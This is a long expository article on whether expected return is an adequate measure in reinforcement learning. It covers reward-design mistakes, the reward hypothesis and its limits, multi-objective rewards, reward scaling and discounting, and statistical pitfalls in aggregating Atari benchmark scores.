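A τ of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on the order of only about 53 or 54 pairs in 100, when chance alone would give 50. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since averages over only ten agents are imprecise, and noise pulls τ towards zero. But Booth and colleagues retested some of the most extreme cases with 1,000 agents per setting, and the differences remained. With one reward function, the total true score was between 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

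They also watched 30 people design rewards for this world. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each had about an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. The participants tried about four reward functions each, and 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

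Of the 30, 53% submitted a reward function that failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Even an agent that maximised one of these reward functions perfectly would have done worse on the true score than the best possible agent. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 17% of the submissions failed.

Booth and colleagues trace many of these failures to the way people chose the numbers. Most participants (83%) judged how good each situation was and assigned rewards in that order. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and gave it 1, then gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Each number seems sensible alone, but the agent gets 0.3 on every step that it is hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy under this reward is to stand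 at the water and drink forever.

A single weight can be enough to cause this. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues trained agents in the same world on two reward functions that differed only in the payment for being hungry but not thirsty. With a payment of 0, the agents ended with an average true score of about 32. With a payment of 1.5, the average was 1.2. An agent that stays at the water under the second reward can collect up to 300 points per episode without eating once. (The 32 is itself an average over very uneven results, since the standard deviation was 43.)

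The study's other headline figure is that 68% of experts overfitted their reward function, meaning they tuned it to suit one learning setup at the expense of others. This figure needs more care. It refers to 15 of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward function these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a case as overfitting if a discarded reward function beat the submitted one by 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes with any of the three. That margin is only four steps without hunger per episode, and using three algorithms gave each case three chances to reach it. Some cases were extreme, however. One participant discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

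All of this comes from one small world with a known true score. In a harder task, designers may be more careful, but they are also less likely to notice a mistake.

### An unfair contest between algorithms

Overfitted rewards are a particular problem when researchers compare algorithms by return. Suppose a team develops algorithm A, adjusts the reward until A learns well, then trains algorithm B on the same reward and finds that B gets a lower return. Both algorithms had the same task and reward, but the team chose that reward by watching A. A different reward function for the same goal might have put B ahead, and the weak correlations in Hungry-Thirsty suggest that such reversals could be common.

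The same doubt applies to ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of an algorithm to see whether that part helps. If the designers tuned the reward with that part in place, a drop in performance may only mean that the reward no longer suits the algorithm.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward function. One defines the problem and stays fixed. The other is a training aid, which researchers may adjust for each algorithm as they would a learning rate. A fair comparison would then give A and B the same amount of tuning and judge both by the fixed version. Without a fixed version, one algorithm may earn a higher return only because the reward was designed around it.

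### Checking a reward against human rankings

The fixed version still has to be right. One way to check it before training anything is to see whether it ranks behaviour as a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turned this idea into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of recorded episodes, or pairs of gambles between episodes, and says which is better. A program then computes the returns under the proposed reward function and checks whether they put each pair in the same order. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties:

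σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the person's ranking and the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their worked example uses the driving returns from Knox's lecture: 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a risky car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above the parked car by reward. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

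If the designer changes the reward for a crash from −50 to −100, the risky car's expected return falls to −1 and the coefficient rises to 1. Yet the new reward would still rank a car that crashes on one trip in twelve above a parked car. The coefficient reflects only the comparisons included, and it counts every disagreement equally, however dangerous. Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise choosing episodes that differ widely. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 varied episodes had an average correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200, and using 25 episodes raised this to 0.93.

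In a study of whether the score helps designers, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. All of them saw an expert's ranking of 12 episodes. With only this ranking, they chose the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each function's score, and to 95% with a chart of the disagreements with the expert's ranking. They also rated the work as much less demanding with this extra help.

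The "expert" in this study was a program that ranked episodes by their true score, so the coefficient gave participants reliable information that a real project might not have. A person's ranking takes time and may contain mistakes. Two participants liked the coefficient on its own least of the three options because a single number gave them too little detail.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test that used human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, and 11 practitioners then set all eight weights of the reward function. Five of them saw the returns of the clips under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the first group's final reward functions landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for agents trained on the second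 group's.

The gap is large, but the groups are small. The first group's mean of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20 among five people, is what one near-perfect reward function and four useless ones would produce, so one participant probably accounts for all of that group's success. The coefficient also didn't make the work quick, since participants who saw it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

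Muslimani and colleagues therefore also tried using an algorithm to learn the reward function. They replaced the count of agreements with a smooth approximation, so that the algorithm could adjust the reward function to raise that function's coefficient. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the learned rewards did as well as or better than rewards learned by the usual method from the same kind of human comparisons. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they better captured differences between preferred driving styles.

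## Would a perfect reward function make the total enough?

Bad weights, leftover shaping and trial-and-error tuning are mistakes that a better designer could avoid. If a designer avoided them and wrote a reward function that captured exactly what they wanted, the expected return might be all that anyone needs to know about an agent.

The best-known statement of this optimistic view is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis, which also appears in his textbook with Barto, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. Much of the support for it comes from economics.

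### Why one number could be enough

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent a person's preferences between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from their four conditions:

- Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent (completeness).
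- Preferences don't run in circles (transitivity).
- Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted (independence).
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).

A person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

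The utilities come from the person's own choices. In the driving example, let a successful trip have a utility of 1 and a crash 0. By continuity, there is some probability of success p at which the person is indifferent between letting the car drive and leaving it parked, and the utility of the parked car is that p. Knox and colleagues derive the indifference point from the reward, whereas here the person states p and the reward follows from it. Someone who would accept at most one crash in a million trips gives the parked car a utility of 0.999999. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips scores 0.9, well below the parked car.

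Utility belongs to a whole episode, whereas reward arrives step by step, but the conversion is easy. At each step, the designer pays the agent the change in utility:

reward = u(history including this step) − u(history before it)

The intermediate values cancel, as they do in progress scores, so the return equals the utility of the whole episode. Therefore, if a person's preferences meet the four conditions, there is a reward function whose expected return ranks every policy correctly, whatever that person values.

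However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the episode began. Most reward functions are Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. For these, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a car gets a quick crossing or a slow one, and a ten-second wait must come before one of the two. Without discounting, the condition requires that the person not care which crossing the wait comes before. If that holds for every step and every pair of continuations, a step is worth the same whatever follows it, so its value can be added to the total.

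With discounting, a step may also shrink the importance of everything after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some Markov reward r and discount factor γ satisfy

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

and the resulting expected utility reproduces the preferences. The discount factor may differ from step to step. A plain sum requires γ to be 1 throughout. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion: unless preferences meet an extra additivity condition, the agent may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

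Silver, Singh and colleagues make a better-known, similar-sounding claim in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". Sutton is one of the four, and they explicitly separate this idea from his reward hypothesis, which is about whether a reward can express any goal. They argue that pursuing even one simple reward in a rich enough world requires perception, planning, language and other abilities. For example, an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble may have to understand tides, persuade people to help, or build a corporation to collect as many as possible. As evidence from a much simpler world, they cite AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences in Go and whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

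### A pair of shoes that no reward can ask for

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Its simplest example has two situations and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each situation.

Imagine a robot that visits two shelves in turn and takes either a left or a right shoe from each. It should end up with one of each, in either order. The reward can depend on the shelf and the shoe, but not on what the robot is already holding. Let a and b be the rewards for a left and a right shoe at the first shelf, and c and d the corresponding rewards at the second.

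| First shelf | Second shelf | Return | A pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | a + d | Yes |
| Right | Left | b + c | Yes |
| Left | Left | a + c | No |
| Right | Right | b + d | No |

The returns of the two good policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two bad ones. If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, their sum would be higher too, so no choice of numbers works. A designer can favour one correct order, for example by setting a and d to 1 and b and c to 0. Left-then-right would score 2, but right-then-left would score 0, which is worse than either bad policy. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor in every row.

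Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth condition. A left shoe is worth having only if a right one follows, so its value isn't the same whatever comes next. (Abel and colleagues also give an example in which two policies differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues don't accept that one as a goal, since both policies lead to identical results.)

The four-by-four grid has the same problem if the task is to keep moving in any one direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason: if two policies are both optimal under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. Similarly, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because whenever that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is too.

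To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. People don't choose tasks at random, so this doesn't show how often a designer will run into the problem. But their method is practical for small environments. It either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, and its running time stays manageable as the problem grows. In a shorter version of the paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, they suggest using it to check whether the agent's description of its situation leaves out something the task requires.

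A designer who wants one particular policy never has this difficulty, as long as the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that the designer can give a reward of +1 when the agent does what the policy would do and −1 otherwise, though writing this reward requires already having the policy.

### What memory restores, and its price

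The shoe problem disappears if the robot's situation includes what it is holding. The designer can then set the reward to 1 for the missing shoe and 0 for a duplicate. A language-model agent often doesn't need this change, because a verifier that inspects the finished work can check whether the parts match, whichever came first. Reward machines generalize this idea. They track which stage the task has reached, and the reward depends on that stage as well as the latest step.

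An agent can easily remember one fact about its past, but remembering everything is much harder. With four possible moves per step, an agent on the grid has about a million possible sequences of moves after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. A reward that depends on the entire history could assign a different value to each sequence, and the agent would have little chance of learning them from experience. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues add that a limited agent or observer may be unable even to compute such a reward. In practice, somebody has to decide which facts are worth remembering, and the total is correct only if they choose well.

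Some goals remain out of reach even with a complete memory. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal, including Markov rewards, reward machines, logical formulas and long-run averages. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. They found gaps almost everywhere. A logical formula is either true or false of an episode, so in a world without chance it can't put three fixed policies in strict order. A long-run average ignores anything that happens only at the start. The most expressive methods cover all the rest, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no one can optimise them in general. (They considered only policies without memory, and they left a proper study of how hard each method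 is to optimise for later.)

One goal researchers have examined is to make some outcome at least 50% likely, with no credit for going beyond 50%. Rewarding the agent for each episode in which the outcome occurs gives it a higher average reward at 80% than at 50%. No other way of scoring single episodes avoids this, because the threshold applies to how often the outcome occurs across all episodes.

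Limits on harm can cause the same trouble. Suppose a company wants its cars to earn as many points as possible while crashing on no more than 1% of trips. Policy A earns 8 points per trip and never crashes, while B earns 10 points and crashes on 2% of trips, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip before each trip decides whether the car drives or stays parked and earns nothing. A now averages 4 points per trip with no crashes, while B averages 5 points and crashes on 1% of trips. Since B is now within the limit, the company prefers it. This reversal violates the independence condition.

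Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and conclude that goals with such limits don't always fit their definition of a goal. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether goals that break the conditions are unreasonable. A cap on average harm is an ordinary requirement, so it seems better to treat the conflict as a gap in the reward hypothesis than as a mistake by whoever sets the cap.

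Completeness is also more demanding than it looks. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals whose parts can't be compared or measured on a common scale. For example, someone may be unable to say how many hours of delay are as bad as one death, which is different from being indifferent between the two. Any single reward that covers both has to include an answer to that question.

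### Several goals in one total

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They object to the assumption that reward is a single number, but not to reward maximisation itself. They would give the agent a vector of rewards, one for each objective.

Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weights can't select every good compromise. Suppose there are two objectives, and policy A always earns (10, 0), policy B always earns (0, 10), and policy C always earns (4, 4). With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. For any w, A or B totals at least 5, so C never comes first. But someone whose utility is the smaller of the two amounts would choose C, which gives them 4, over A or B, which give them 0.

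Another difficulty is that if safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties, no finite crash penalty is large enough. With a penalty of a million points, an extra crash risk of one in ten million lowers the expected total by 0.1 points, so a time saving worth 0.2 points outweighs it. Subramani and colleagues likewise note that no real-valued score can represent some strict-priority rankings.

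The two groups also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem will cover it. Vamplew and colleagues instead treat a single reward as the special case, a vector with one entry. They add that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total has no basis for doing so.

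A single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so the point about weights weakens the reward hypothesis less than it first appears to. A designer can keep running totals of x and y and give the agent a single reward of min(x, y) at the end of the episode, which ranks C first. Whether this is the right reward depends on what the utility is supposed to apply to.

### Average first, or judge first?

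Add a policy D, which flips a coin at the start of each episode and then behaves like A or like B. It earns (10, 0) or (0, 10) at even odds, so its average is (5, 5). The utility min(x, y) now gives two different scores:

averaging first: min(5, 5) = 5

taking the utility first: ½ × min(10, 0) + ½ × min(0, 10) = 0

Policy C scores 4 either way, so D beats C if we average the outcomes before applying the utility function, and loses if we apply the function to each episode and then average. Researchers call the first score scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. As *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) points out, two users with the same utility function can prefer different policies for this reason alone. The order makes no difference when the utility function is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

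Whether to average results before or after calculating their utility depends on how people experience them. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that edits large numbers of videos every day. The company cares about its average power use and speed, so averaging first makes sense. A patient who will have a treatment only once experiences a single outcome rather than the average, so the utility of each outcome should be calculated first.

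The order in which utility and averaging are applied also largely settles the dispute between Silver and Vamplew. A single reward with enough memory can represent a utility applied to each episode, but no single reward can represent one applied to averages, even with unlimited memory. A and B are worth 0 each and a coin flip between them is worth 5, but an expected total can never rank a coin flip above both of its possible results.

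Even where a single reward exists, learning from it is harder. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear utility breaks the Bellman equation, the rule that gave the values on the grid. Many learning algorithms depend on this equation, which works only if the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. Under min(x, y), an agent that earns (10, 0) and then (0, 3) has a utility of 3, though each part alone has a utility of 0. The agent therefore has to know what it has already collected. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes recent work on methods that take this into account, which allow goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

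Sometimes utility should be applied to each step. Mertens and colleagues note that the risk of injury rises faster than the force of a collision, so several light bumps aren't equivalent to one hard crash. Their main example requires applying utility at several levels at once. Three employees share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and more skilled employees absorb less of it. The most skilled worker absorbs an average of 17.5 units per day on the worst task. The harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day or 400 in a 30-day month. If this worker always does the worst task, the average day is fairly safe, but the month adds up to 525 units. A colleague who takes over for a day absorbs 28 or 56 units. Mertens and colleagues found that judging exposure by the day, by the month or by the long-run average led to different schedules, and considering all three together led to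 yet another.

### Ranking policies and describing them

Suppose one person's preferences meet all the conditions and the reward function captures them. Expected return then ranks every policy correctly for that person. They need nothing else to choose between two policies, but the returns need not show what either policy does.

The return of Silver and colleagues' pebble collector is exactly the number of pebbles it collected, and if pebbles are all that matters, more is better. But an agent that walked along the beach could collect the same number as one that persuaded the neighbours to dig up the coast. Someone who cares about the coast can't tell from the count which agent to prefer.

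Readers with other preferences also can't recover their own ranking from the total. If a tester publishes only x + y, policies A, B and D all score 10 and C scores 8. A reader who values y three times as much as x would give A 10 points, B 30 and D 20, but can't calculate this from the published scores. The averages of x and y would be enough for this reader and anyone else who uses a weighted sum, but not for the patient who has the treatment once. Policy D averages (5, 5), and so does a policy that earns (5, 5) every time. If each episode is scored by the smaller of its two amounts, D scores 0 and the other policy scores 5. Readers need the results of individual episodes to see this difference.

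## Can totals be compared across scales, time horizons and tasks?

Two returns are easiest to compare when both policies faced the same task, reward function and time limit. In published work, researchers often compare agents trained with different discount factors, or average scores from dozens of games that each have their own points system. Each comparison needs a conversion, and the choice of conversion can decide which agent ranks first.

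### Multiplying a reward and adding to it

If a designer multiplies every reward by 100, the policies keep their order, but a gap of 3 points in expected return becomes a gap of 300. A reader therefore can't interpret the size of a gap without knowing what a point stands for. Percentage differences also depend on the designer's choices. Returns of 10 and 12 differ by 20%, but if the designer adds a fixed bonus of 90 to every episode, they become 100 and 102, which differ by 2%.

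Adding a constant to every step is riskier, because a longer episode collects it more often. If the constant is c and the episode has T steps,

new return = old return + c × T

If an agent gets 15 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step, finishing in 10 steps earns 15 − 10 = 5, and finishing in 20 earns 15 − 20 = −5. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the two returns become 25 and 35. The slower episode now scores higher, and the best plan is to delay reaching the goal for as long as possible.

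Adding a constant c to every reward does not change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length. The ranking also stays the same in a task that never ends, provided the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ < 1, because every policy then gains the same amount, c/(1 − γ).

Even a change to the rewards that preserves every ranking can affect what an agent learns. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a row of nine positions and multiplied the rewards by various constants. They measured performance in the original units, so a perfect learner would have scored the same each time. Performance fell rapidly when the rewards were much smaller or much larger than 1, because the size of each learning update grows with the size of the returns. Adding a constant to every reward can also affect learning.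 *Return-based Scaling* (2021) describes an Atari game in which a large penalty at every step delayed learning until the researchers corrected for it.

### A ghost worth no more than a pellet

Point values vary widely across Atari games, which made it hard to use the same learning settings for all of them. Winning a rally in Pong earns 1 point, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. DQN therefore clipped the rewards, replacing any above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1.

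Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes the agent's goal. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that most nonzero rewards in these games lie outside that range, so a clipped agent maximises how often it scores rather than how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, two pellets give 50 points and a clipped return of 2, while one ghost can give 1,600 points but a clipped return of only 1. Researchers report the game's own points, so an agent can do well on its training reward and still get a poor published score.

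Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced reward clipping with Pop-Art, which tracks the average and spread of the values the agent is learning and rescales them to a similar size in every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the new agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The agent trained with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, yet it ended with more points. Across 57 games, the new agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference +34%, so the apparent size of the improvement depends heavily on which average is reported.

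*Return-based Scaling* suggests that clipping worked surprisingly well on Atari because many of the games happen to favour a player who collects a lot of rewards, regardless of their size. Clipping may not work as well on other tasks.

Rescaling mattered more when a single agent had to learn all 57 games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the agent with rescaling reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without rescaling, it reached about 60% with clipped rewards and almost 0% with unclipped ones. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents mostly learn compressed values instead, so that a large reward still counts for more than a small one but no longer overwhelms it.

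### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

The discount factor is a second cause of the Time Pilot result, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. A discounted return multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 229 steps away counts for about a tenth of its value (0.99²²⁹ ≈ 0.1).

How long that is in seconds depends on the length of a step. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the reward is 22.9 seconds away. The simulated car at the junctions had steps of 0.2 seconds, which makes it 46 seconds. Another driving study in the audit by Knox and colleagues used the same γ with steps of 2 seconds, which makes it more than seven and a half minutes. Atari agents usually act about 15 times a second, so their horizon is only about 15 seconds, and an agent that rushes to the next level may not account for the reward it loses later as a result.

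The discount factor can also reverse a ranking. Suppose policy A earns 1 point after 10 steps and policy B earns 2 points after 100 steps. Without discounting, the totals are 1 and 2. With γ = 0.99, they become 0.90 and 0.73, so A comes first. With γ = 0.999, they are 0.99 and 1.81, and B is ahead again.

Castro points out that when two agents are trained with different discount factors, it isn't clear which policy is better. Reporting undiscounted totals gives the agents a common measure, though not the one they were trained to maximize. Castro recommends that papers state the discount factors used in training and in evaluation, and use the same evaluation discount factor for all the agents compared.

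Training without discounting would remove the mismatch, but it often gives worse agents. Hessel and colleagues note that agents trained on discounted rewards often end up with higher undiscounted returns, because a short horizon is easier to learn. In their row of nine positions, a step to the left lost 1 point, steps to the right earned small amounts, and reaching the right-hand end earned 9. Agents did best with γ between 0.5 and 0.9. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a study of agents that tune another algorithm's settings, also found that a larger γ let the agent plan further ahead but made its learning less stable.

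Undiscounted reporting has its own drawback when the only reward comes at the goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, without discounting, an agent has no incentive to arrive sooner. A success after 10 steps and one after 100 both return 1, whereas with γ = 0.99 they would return 0.90 and 0.37.

Time horizons also depend on the experimenter's settings. Atari experiments range from 100,000 agent steps of training to 50 million, and Castro cites research in which the ranking of algorithms depended heavily on that choice. Many games give the player several lives, and software libraries differ in when they end an episode. By default, two popular libraries end the training episode when the agent loses a life, and two others end it when the game is over. Castro found that this setting alone could have a large effect on DQN's scores.

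### Putting different games on one scale

To average over games, researchers first convert each score to a common unit. The usual formula for Atari is

normalised score = (agent − random) / |human − random|

where "random" is the score of an agent that acts at random and "human" is the score of a games tester employed for the original DQN research. If random play earns 100 points and the tester earned 1,100, an agent with 600 points gets 0.5. The formula cancels any multiplication of a game's points and any fixed bonus per episode. It can't cancel a constant added to every step, since that changes each score by a different amount.

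A score of 1 means the agent matches the tester, but there is no upper limit, so one game can dominate the mean. An agent that scores 10, 0.5 and 0.5 on three games has a mean of 3.67, although it plays two of them at half the tester's level. An agent that scores 1.2 on every game has a mean of only 1.2.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In an average over 55 games, that one score adds more than 0.9 to an agent's mean, nearly as much as raising the agent from random play to the human tester's level on every game.

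The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of average. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that averaging score ratios can put algorithms in an arbitrary order. Suppose algorithm A scores 10 and 20 on two tasks, and B scores 20 and 10. If A is the reference, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so B looks 25% better. If B is the reference, A looks 25% better. A geometric mean avoids this reversal because √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so A and B tie whichever is the reference. But it still treats equal ratios as equally hard to achieve, which is doubtful in a game whose later levels are harder.

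### The middle half, the profile and the odds

The median of 10, 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, a fairer summary than the mean of 3.67. But an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed several other summaries, all of which start from one normalised score per training run on each task.

The *interquartile mean* pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few extreme scores can't dominate it, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

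A *performance profile* replaces a single number with a curve that shows, for every threshold τ, the share of runs that scored above τ. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first algorithm is better at every threshold, but this rarely happens across many tasks. On Atari, the algorithm IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above thresholds of 2 and higher, but a smaller share above lower thresholds.

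The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task:

P(X > Y) = average over tasks of P(X's score on the task > Y's score on the task)

Counting how often one agent beats another ignores the size of each win, so beating another agent by 1% on every task counts the same as doubling its scores. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall below a target normalized score such as 1, with no credit for exceeding it.

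Applied to the two imaginary agents, with four identical runs per game, these measures disagree:

| Measure | Scores 10, 0.5, 0.5 | Scores 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67 | 1.2 |
| Median | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Interquartile mean | 2.08 | 1.2 |
| Share of runs above 1 | 33% | 100% |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Probability of beating the other | 33% | 67% |

The interquartile mean still favours the uneven agent here, because its best game supplies a third of the runs and trimming removes only the top quarter. If the agent also scored 0.5 on a fourth game, trimming would remove every score of 10 and the result would drop to 0.5. The measure also discards the worst quarter of the runs, the ones that a user who needs reliability should look at.

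### What a re-analysis found in 2021

Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to recheck published results. Their main case was Atari 100k, which allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Most papers were based on three or five training runs per algorithm and reported a median with no margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

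The medians varied so much that the algorithm DER may well have been better than OTR, even though published figures suggested the reverse. Small samples also biased the median. Using 5 runs instead of 100 raised the expected median for SPR by 0.03, when SPR's advantage over a rival was about 0.08. A reasonably precise median needed 50 to 100 runs, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer.

Some of the apparent progress came from different ways of scoring. Most researchers reported an agent's score at the end of training, but the reported result for an algorithm called CURL was its best score during training. When Agarwal and colleagues used the best score for another algorithm, DER, it scored far higher than CURL.

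Other benchmarks had similar problems. On six simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests how well agents generalise, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% probability of beating the older method on a given task, and one had a 40–50% probability, no better than chance.

### Which tasks count, and how much

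Better averaging methods don't determine which tasks should be included. The order of DQN and Rainbow depended on the subset of games, even though Castro ran each agent five times per game and reported human-normalised interquartile means with margins of error, as Agarwal and colleagues advise. Researchers often test on a subset to save computing time, and their subsets differ. Castro therefore advises them to put less weight on the aggregate and to analyse the games one by one. He also recommends tuning agents on one set of games and comparing them on another, a practice that has become less common.

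More training runs would not remove this dependence. Tanaka and Mahmood ran both agents 100 times on each of five Atari games that earlier researchers had picked to predict results on the full set. On a scale from 0 to 100, Rainbow's median was 57 and DQN's was 23, averaged over the five games. Rainbow's 5th percentile, 49, was far above DQN's 95th, 28. These runs leave little doubt that Rainbow scores higher on the five games, but they can't show how the two agents would compare on the others.

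Equal weighting is also a choice. If a suite contains four variants of one pinball game, pinball counts four times. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues proposed setting the weights through an imaginary contest. One player chooses an algorithm to get the highest score, and an opponent chooses tasks to make that score as low as possible. The opponent's best mix of tasks supplies the weights. In the three-game example, the opponent would give the first game a weight of at most about 7%, since any more would let the agent with the 10 overtake the steady one. (They also let the opponent choose the reference algorithm, and they score each run by the share of the reference's runs that it matches or beats, so no score can exceed 1.)

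They applied this method to 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks and ran every combination 10,000 times. That was enough to separate the top two algorithms from the other nine, but not to rank the two against each other or to order the rest. PPO, one of the most widely used algorithms, had the lowest estimated score. But they drew each algorithm's settings at random, so the experiment measured how well the algorithms work without tuning, while most papers report results after tuning.

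### How many training runs are enough?

Most researchers can't do ten thousand runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for the smallest number that would be enough. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic small tasks, which gave them nearly exact averages. Then they simulated experiments of various sizes and checked how often the margins of error that papers usually report would have contained the right answer. They computed these margins by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random many times to see how much the average changes.

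They concluded that researchers should not trust these margins with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. Even with 100 runs, a typical 95% interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. When an opponent set the weights, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm was better on every task.

Agarwal and colleagues were more optimistic, finding that bootstrap intervals were good from about ten runs per game. But they pooled 26 games and could trim extreme scores, while Jordan, White and colleagues used the plain mean, which includes the failures, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. A researcher who wants to know which algorithm fails least often should probably plan for the larger number of runs. That is hardly possible on Atari. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more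 games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so 100 runs per game would take over 20,000 days.

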